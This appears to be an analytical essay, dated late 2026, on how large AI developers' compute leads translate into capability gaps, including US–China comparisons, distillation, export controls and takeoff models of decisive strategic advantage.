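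At fivefold annual growth, a ratio of 3.3 equals about nine months, but individual leads lasted much longer or shorter than their ratios implied. GPT-4's ratio of 7.7 implied a lead of 15 months, and Google exceeded GPT-4's compute after nine. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's ratio of 2.3 implied only six months, but its lead lasted 14. Developers attempt a record-size run only every year or two, so how long a lead lasts depends more on when the next attempt happens than on the size of the lead.

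### The largest runs of 2026

Nobody has published a well-founded estimate of the training compute used for the largest models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Most higher figures are based on the hardware that developers probably had.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* considers about 10²⁷ FLOP a reasonable estimate of the training compute for both Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips, which is about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Either would provide about 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, so three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same total, "probably" for Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5.

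The table ends xAI's lead on 23 April 2026, the release date Epoch AI gives for GPT-5.5 Pro. If GPT-5.5 was a smaller run, xAI led for longer or lost the record to Anthropic. Bhatia estimates that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra also used about the same amount of compute, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimates therefore put at least two developers at roughly the same level in 2026, but they are far too rough to show which was ahead.

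Part of the increase since 2025 may come from training at lower precision. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's totals count both kinds equally. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its recorded compute with the same chips in the same time.

### How many developers are close behind

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind. Many developers have been that close. According to the figures in *Compute-intensive models*, fifteen had trained a model with at least a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute by the end of 2024, including Mistral AI in France, the Saudi oil company Aramco and four Chinese companies. The count excludes developers that only extended another developer's model.

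Grok 3 raised the record for training compute nearly tenfold, and at that point only xAI and Google had runs above a tenth of the new record. By mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had runs above that level, although Meta's, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The largest Chinese run, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, had used about a thirteenth of Grok 3's compute.

Two Chinese developers exceeded GPT-4's estimated training compute in 2024. Zhipu AI did so with GLM-4-Plus 17 months after GPT-4's release, and ByteDance did so with Doubao-pro after 19 months. The 17-month figure is less certain because Epoch AI inferred GLM-4-Plus's compute from its test scores. Both lags are shorter than the 2.4 years that separated US and Chinese chip stocks at the end of 2025. A developer needs only enough chips for one run, so a country with a small stock can stay closer in training runs than in total compute.

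Forecasts differ widely on how many models will be trained with nearly as much compute as the largest. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run's training compute, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. They forecast the world's total training compute, then divided it among models of different sizes based on how it was divided in earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute accounted for 90% of all recorded training compute.

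Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives lower numbers, based on a direct count. In the median year, only three models used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The count has grown by about 11% a year and would reach 11 in 2030 if that growth continued. Epoch AI calls the trend weak, and its other scenarios range from 3 to 56 models.

Both forecasts depend heavily on how concentrated compute will be. Kumar and Manning note that if the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Both forecasts also count models rather than developers, and one developer can release several. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic released two of the five models that Epoch AI estimated were trained with at least a tenth of Grok 3's compute.

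### Release dates and missing models

The record uses release dates, but developers finish training earlier. OpenAI has said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. This delay varies between developers, which distorts the measured leads. If two companies finish training at the same time, but one releases its model after two months and the other after seven, the first will seem to have caught up five months sooner.

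Models that developers never announce are missing from the data. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period probably become public, but that assumption may have been safer when developers released nearly everything they trained. A company that uses its best model only for its own research could now hold the record for training compute without anyone outside knowing.

Many public models have no compute figure either. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but gives no estimates for these three. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their test scores reflect the compute used to answer as well as to train, so the method of estimating training compute from test scores does not work for them.

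### Compute outside the main run

A model's training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Developers then refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Epoch AI's totals are meant to include both stages, but outsiders have less information about the second. DeepSeek disclosed enough about its reasoning model R1 to support an estimate that the second stage added about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13%, to the compute used to pretrain V3. Closed developers may now devote a much larger share of their training compute to this stage.

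Most compute goes to experiments and serving customers rather than to training a final model. Kumar and Manning assumed that models for public release would take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

A single record run can use a far smaller share of a company's compute. The LessWrong estimate for Mythos and Spud assumes that each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025. A three-month run on 300 megawatts would use 15% to 30% of that capacity while it lasted, or 4% to 8% of what the same capacity could compute in a year. Total spending on compute is growing quickly. Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

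The size of a developer's largest run depends largely on how it chooses to use its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI and its rivals spent heavily on experiments in 2025 to find better training methods before committing to longer runs. xAI put more compute into a single run and held the record for over a year, even though OpenAI had far more compute in total.

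A developer also has to be able to run the model after training it. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI would probably have to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of Nvidia's 72-chip systems, which can serve larger models cheaply. xAI had fewer users, so it could offer a bigger model sooner. On this account, OpenAI's commercial success pushed it towards smaller models, and xAI ranked first by largest training run despite being less successful commercially.

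### Why runs do not last for years

A developer with fewer chips than a rival could in principle match its training compute by training for longer. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer that starts a run early commits itself to older ones.

A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or methods after the run begins. A run of *L* years gets *L* years of computation, but starting *L* years before the deadline makes each dollar less productive by a factor of *e*^(−*rL*), where *r* is the logarithm of the annual rate of progress. The result is proportional to

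*L* × *e*^(−*rL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing speed per dollar each year. Together that is 4.05-fold, so *r* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress would shorten it. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months.

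Epoch AI also estimates a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest runs would reach that limit around May 2027. Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips during a run, so the assumption of fixed hardware is too strict. Better algorithms are harder to adopt partway through a run.

The limit on run length makes it harder to compensate for a small cluster by training longer. A company with a third of the leader's chips can match a three-month run by training for nine months, although it finishes six months later if both start together. If the leader also trains for nine months, the other company would need more chips or a run too long to be worthwhile. As runs approach the limit, leads in training compute should therefore more closely match leads in cluster size.

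Growth in training compute would also slow if runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Without the recent 1.4-fold annual increase in run length, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a 3.3-fold lead would equal 11 months of growth instead of nine. Developers could avoid the slowdown by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites.

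For now, the largest clusters are far from this limit. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 days. In six and a half months it could reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects for 2028. This is an upper bound, because three companies share the site and each has other uses for its chips. Training data may also run short, since the same text projects that the 2028 model will have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

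## From more compute to better AI: how much of the lead carries over

A compute lead produces a shorter lead in capability. American companies' fourteenfold lead over Chinese ones in AI chips equals about 2.4 years of growth, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best American ones on most tests. More than half of the difference arises because methods improve while the follower is catching up, so it needs less compute to match the leader's earlier models. Copying probably explains much of the rest.

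### Effective compute

Two developers with the same chips can get very different results from them. To compare the two, researchers multiply the hardware by the quality of the methods:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is measured against a fixed older method. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²⁵, the new method has an efficiency of 3, and each chip running it counts as three chips running the old one.

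Suppose a leader trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a rival can use only 10²⁷. The rival can match the leader's model if its methods are twice as efficient as the leader's. If efficiency normally multiplies by *a* each year, doubling it takes ln(2)/ln(*a*) years.

Estimates of *a* differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and Epoch AI's usual figure is threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers efficiency from test scores, training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold, or ninefold among the models with the best algorithms of their time.

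| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Progress needed to offset half the compute | Progress needed to offset a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3× | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 5 months | 15 months |
| 9× | 4 months | 13 months |

A rival with half the compute therefore needs methods four to twelve months ahead of the leader's to make up the difference. That range may be too narrow, since the sixfold estimate has a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The rival also has to stay ahead in methods, because the leader regains its twofold advantage once it adopts the same ones.

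A rival also can't reach a factor of two just by collecting small improvements and multiplying their gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested common improvements on small language models, first separately and then in combination. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combination was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

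Progress in methods also shortens leads when nobody has better methods than anyone else. By the time a follower owns as many chips as the leader has today, it will be using better algorithms than the leader uses today, so it can match the leader's present AI before it matches the leader's present chips. The time-equivalent lead in effective compute is

*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g* × *a*),

where *R* is the lead ratio and *g* is the annual growth of physical compute. With chip stocks tripling every year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows ninefold. A fourteenfold lead then equals only 14 months.

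### Why large investors get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as chips and algorithms improve for everyone. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into *b* operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), and therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

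Both functions rise over time, so a given performance gets cheaper (Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In the basic version of the model, each developer's spending stays constant from year to year, all developers benefit equally from each improvement, and each can use only the models it trains itself. The largest investor is then always the first to reach a new capability. Smaller investors reach it later, but by then the largest has reached more advanced ones. The model does not specify how long the delay is. If chips and algorithms together improve about fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach each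 capability about 20 months after the leader, for as long as the trend lasts.

Dropping the assumptions can widen or narrow the gap. It widens because leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their best algorithms secret and design their own chips. Published model parameters, theft, customer access to leading models and ceilings on performance narrow it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them.

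### Why small developers might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that AI as a whole behaves somewhat like digit recognition, because returns to compute fall so steeply. They start from a scaling law, a curve fitted to past training runs. It relates compute *C* to loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

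*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the loss above that floor.

The paper compares a leader with a "meek" developer whose training budget stays at $1,000. Both start with that budget, which buys *C*₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP, and both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, or 3.92-fold together. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years the gap in loss is

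1070 × [(3.92ᵗ *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ *C*₀)^(−0.155)].

The gap widens at first, because the leader's compute grows faster. It peaks when the derivative is zero, at

*t* = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.92)] / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) ≈ 3.3 years,

and then closes. With these values the gap is about 0.20 at its peak and 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small developer. An older scaling law, with flatter returns, would delay the peak to about ten years.

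However, the small developer's lag in time keeps growing. In year 3.3 it uses as much effective compute as the leader used 1.6 years earlier, and in year ten it is 4.8 years behind. The two models are therefore compatible. Large investors can reach each level of performance first, by a growing number of years, while the difference in loss shrinks towards zero.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on whether small differences in loss still make large differences in what AI can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that they mostly do not, since scores on a standard knowledge test flatten out as loss falls. But they find that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that require getting several steps right. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 12%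 of the time.

The paper's own measure of how hard it is to tell two models apart is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. To be 95% sure which model predicts text better, an ideal observer needs about 13 word fragments at the peak of the gap and 30 after ten years. Although the number more than doubles, 30 fragments is still only about one sentence.

The scaling law also describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which models can acquire skills that no text contains, or for contests between AI systems, where a slightly better player may win most of the time. Both cases matter here because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and a struggle for dominance would be a contest.

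All three later helped write *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which weakens another assumption. Earlier researchers had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. The largest single advance was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its benefit grows with compute. The switch cut the compute needed to reach a modest level of performance by a factor of 7.9, and to reach a higher level by a factor of 29.

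Small developers may therefore gain much less than the 2.8-fold a year used in the *Meek Models* calculation. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Using that rate for the small developer nearly doubles the peak gap, to 0.37, and leaves a gap of 0.25 after ten years. The two developers still converge eventually, but slowly enough that the leader would keep a substantial advantage throughout the period most AI forecasts cover.

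### Measured gaps in late 2026

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to the gap between the US and China.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). On that date, the company was 52 days behind.

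The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies combined, so owning more chips does not guarantee a better model. The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, because it lets Anthropic use its largest site.

Gaps in cybersecurity are larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two slightly older models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Kimi performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.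 Kimi was therefore about five months behind in hacking when its parameters were released, more than twice its lag on Raschka's general index.

Gaps are also larger on tests that developers cannot see in advance. In *How far behind are open models?*, open models trail by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and by four to six months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and followers have good reason to do so if they want to prove they have caught up, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap in general ability.

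The leading American AI companies are much closer to one another. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a new record within weeks.

The table compares these gaps with the corresponding compute gaps. The third column converts each compute lead to time, assuming chip stocks triple every year, and the fourth adds a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency.

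| Leader and follower | Compute lead | In chips alone | With better algorithms | Measured capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese companies, chips owned | 14× | 29 months | 14 months | About 3 to 7 months |
| Anthropic and two Chinese developers, 2025 spending | Over 10× | Over 25 months | Over 12 months | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, chips used in December 2025 | About 1.4× | 4 months | Under 2 months | None in October 2026 |

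The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The lag in that row is for GLM-5.3.

Counting the chips each country owns may exaggerate the American lead, since Chinese developers also rent foreign data centres. Counting chips by where they end up gives a smaller ratio. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That roughly sevenfold lead would still predict a lag of about 11 months, longer than most measured lags.

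### What the record says about the two models

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 closely followed the pattern that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By then Anthropic, which had far more compute than GLM-5.3's developer, had already released a successor, Mythos 5.

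The overall gap has also stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or 7 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found in May that they trailed by four months, or 8 points, in the first months of 2026. The change is too small to show that the gap is growing, but it gives no evidence of convergence.

Some observations favour convergence. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison notes that no model released or promised as open-weight had come so close to the top before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. The evidence in *Meek Models* itself is mixed. Cheap commercial models have converged with the best ones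 on a test of general knowledge, but the gap among models of fixed size seems constant or growing.

None of this tests the central claim of Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson very well. Moonshot and Zhipu are large companies with fast-growing compute, not small developers with fixed budgets, and they can learn from the leader's models. Their success is evidence that a well-funded follower can stay close, which matters for a contest between countries, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer spending $1,000 can.

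### How developers with less compute keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might stay competitive: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

Developers with less compute probably can't make up for it by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips does push them to use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known efficiency improvements. But testing a new method at a realistic scale takes a lot of compute, so the leaders can run more tests. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed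 many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the first large language models based on the Transformer.

Other teams clearly do copy the leaders' advances. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed with their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Once rivals know that something is possible, they have a better idea of where to put their effort.

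Copying has limits, however. A follower that instantly understood a new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get everything they needed from others.

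The most effective of the three is *distillation*, in which the follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This takes little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

How well distillation works varies greatly by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into a model with 7 billion, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A distilled model can nearly match its teacher on one test and be far behind on another, which is one more reason to distrust a small gap on a single benchmark.

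Epoch AI guesses that distillation, averaged over many subjects, cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. The evidence is thin. One of the better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of the reason.

A gain of that size would explain most of the remaining difference between the predicted and measured gaps. If distillation multiplies Chinese developers' effective compute by four, the American lead falls from 14-fold to 3.5-fold, and the predicted lag falls from 14 months to about seven. The lag would be 11 months with a twofold gain and five months with a sixfold gain. The calculation is crude because it treats distillation as a fixed multiplier, although distillation can only bring a follower closer to the leader's level, not past it. It also assumes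 that the leader keeps selling access to its best models. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and if leaders did that regularly, followers would have only older models to learn from.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark tests one model at a time, so it doesn't measure how many copies a developer can run. If two developers had equally good models but one had fourteen times as much compute, they would tie on every benchmark. The one with more compute could still have fourteen times as many copies working on software, weapons design or its next model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. For these purposes, the compute ratio is a better measure of the lead than any test score.

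Public scores, like the record of training runs, also leave out unreleased models, as Raschka cautions. The leader may well hold models back for longer because it is under less pressure to release them, while a follower that publishes its parameters gains attention by releasing quickly.

More compute allows more experiments, so a lead in chips can become a lead in algorithms, and AI that helps with research could strengthen this effect. Epoch AI thinks the benefit from such help has perhaps been noticeable so far but not decisive, and expects it to grow within a few years. Leaders may also have an advantage in data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could pull ahead of open-weight ones if their developers use reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback. That works best for a company with many users and enough chips to serve them.

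These are good reasons to think that a six-month gap in scores understates the American lead, especially in how much work its AI can do, but weaker reasons to expect a larger gap in what the best single model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had far more compute than Chinese developers for years, which has let them run more experiments, yet the measured gap has not grown much.

### Could policy extend the lead to 12 to 24 months?

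Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the most detailed case that the American lead could soon become much larger. It says the lead over Chinese developers is "at least several months" and argues that they have stayed this close through two loopholes. They obtain restricted American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia, where American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

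The essay describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has closed both loopholes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets the abilities of the best 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, policy has stayed the same or loosened, and Chinese models are a few months behind. China then makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and armed forces and selling cheap AI abroad.

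Calculations based on effective compute give the 12-to-24-month figure some support. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and there is no distillation, that is a lead of 13 months. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If the two countries' total stocks of compute reached that 50-fold ratio, the lead would be 21 months. If algorithmic progress sped up to sixfold a year, the two leads would shrink to 10 and 16 months.

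These figures hold only if the restrictions work almost completely. Smugglers would have to fail, foreign data centres would have to turn Chinese customers away, and American companies would have to detect distillation among millions of ordinary users. Chinese researchers could still read published work, hire people who know the leaders' methods and infer a good deal from what new models can do. Partial success would probably produce a lead between today's few months and a year.

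Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its competitors. That is a reason to check its numbers, and those about compute hold up fairly well. There is less evidence for its claim that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. If compounding were already strong, a tenfold difference in spending should have produced a growing gap, but AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" in the seven months after the essay came out. However, seven months is too short to judge controls that Congress has yet to pass, and the large American data centres that opened in 2026 have only begun to produce models.

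## When a lead would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage

Chinese developers trail American ones by about three to seven months on most tests of AI ability, and the leading American companies are almost level with each other. A head start of a few months wouldn't let anyone dominate the world in an ordinary industry, but it might in AI if progress became so fast that a few months brought years of improvement, and if the leader could turn better AI into power before its rivals responded.

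### Bostrom on lags and takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He compares these lengths with the leads in past technology races, which were a few months to a few years, according to KatjaGrace. With leads that long, a fast takeoff would almost certainly have a single winner, and a slow one would have several close competitors. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as the usual lead, and Bostrom thinks it could have either outcome.

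The leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the follower starts its takeoff before the leader finishes, because a takeoff may speed up towards the end. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months, with modest gains in the first ten and most of the improvement in the last two. A follower four months behind is eight months in when the leader finishes, so it has made only modest gains.

Bostrom also expects the lag to change during the race. The lag shrinks when ideas spread between projects, and governments may regulate the leader or seize its winnings. But AI workers might be more loyal than human employees, which would help a leader keep its secrets.

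The gaps measured in 2026 are at the short end of his range. A developer six months ahead would have to get through the decisive part of its takeoff in under six months.

### Kokotajlo's case that a slow takeoff is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 AI Impacts essay on soft takeoff, thought Bostrom's conclusion could hold without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over.

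Several times in the past 300 years, he claims, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. Every project can use public discoveries, but only the leader can use its own secret ones, so it can use more discoveries than any other project even if the rest of the world makes more in total. Spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research, because human institutions would still be slow. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to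 build a bomb.

The military comparison leaves out supplies. A German army of 1939 sent back to 1910 would have had trouble finding enough fuel, ammunition and spare parts. The essay also overstates the value of a six-month lead. It equates that lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years.

Christiano objected mainly to the idea that a project would hoard its inventions. Companies let customers use their inventions because the revenue funds further inventions. A project that refused to sell would earn less, buy less compute and fall behind rivals that trade with one another. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could fund a project for several years, as Google's parent did with DeepMind. He later accepted that this would be harder in an economy growing very fast, where a backer that is rich this year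 could be relatively poor three years later. The cost of compute has since strengthened Christiano's objection. Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, and few backers could pay that much for years without revenue.

The two disagreed less about states. Christiano thought a major power could quite possibly pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up.

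### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. He thought none of his critics had noticed the error.

Suppose the leader has 60 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a month, so the leader is six months ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a month and can gain those 60 in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 600 ideas that the rival lacks.

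Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one after the other. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. This represents the case where every project relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

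He concluded that a widely shared takeoff automatically works against a decisive advantage. But he thought one company could probably still gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share of advanced research was probably larger, since much of the world's compute serves customers, but nobody has measured that share.

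### A simple model of a growing gap

A small calculation can separate the effect of the lead from the effect of faster progress. The leader reaches a threshold, such as AI that can do most AI research, and from then on progresses *k* times as fast as before. The follower reaches the same threshold *L* months later. By then the leader has made

*k* × *L*

months of progress at the old pace.

| Follower's delay (*L*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
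|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 18 months | 18 months | 4.5 years | 15 years | 45 years |

AI data centres that set the record for size have held it for a median of about two months. Six months is near the top of the range for China's lag in AI ability, and 18 months is the middle of the range Anthropic expects for that lag if the United States closes the loopholes in its controls.

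Five years of progress at the old pace would be a very large gap. It is the difference between the best models of December 2026 and those of December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The leader could have designed five years' worth of better software, but it would have had only six months to build factories, weapons or power stations.

The model makes three generous assumptions. First, it has the leader speed up all at once. If its pace instead rises steadily from 1 to *k* over *T* months, its progress by the time the follower reaches the threshold is

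*L* + (*k* − 1)*L*² / (2*T*), for *L* up to *T*.

With *k* = 10 and *T* = 12, a six-month lead then produces a gap of 19.5 months instead of 60. The gap still reaches 60 months, but a year later, when the follower is also at full speed. This gives other countries and companies more time to react.

Second, the model assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If a share *s* of the leader's extra speed reaches the follower through publications, departing employees or training on the leader's outputs, the gap becomes

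*kL* / (1 + *s*(*k* − 1)).

The gap cannot exceed *L*/*s*, however large *k* is. With a leak of 10% (*s* = 0.1), a six-month lead cannot grow beyond five years, even if the leader becomes a thousand times as fast. With *s* = 1, the gap stays at *L*, as in Kokotajlo's analogy of a wind that pushes both cars.

| Gap when *k* = 10 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 6 | *L* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 20 months | 60 months | 180 months |
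| Speed-up spread over a year | 3.5 months | 19.5 months | 126 months |
| 10% of the extra speed leaks | 10.5 months | 32 months | 95 months |
| 50% of the extra speed leaks | 3.6 months | 11 months | 33 months |

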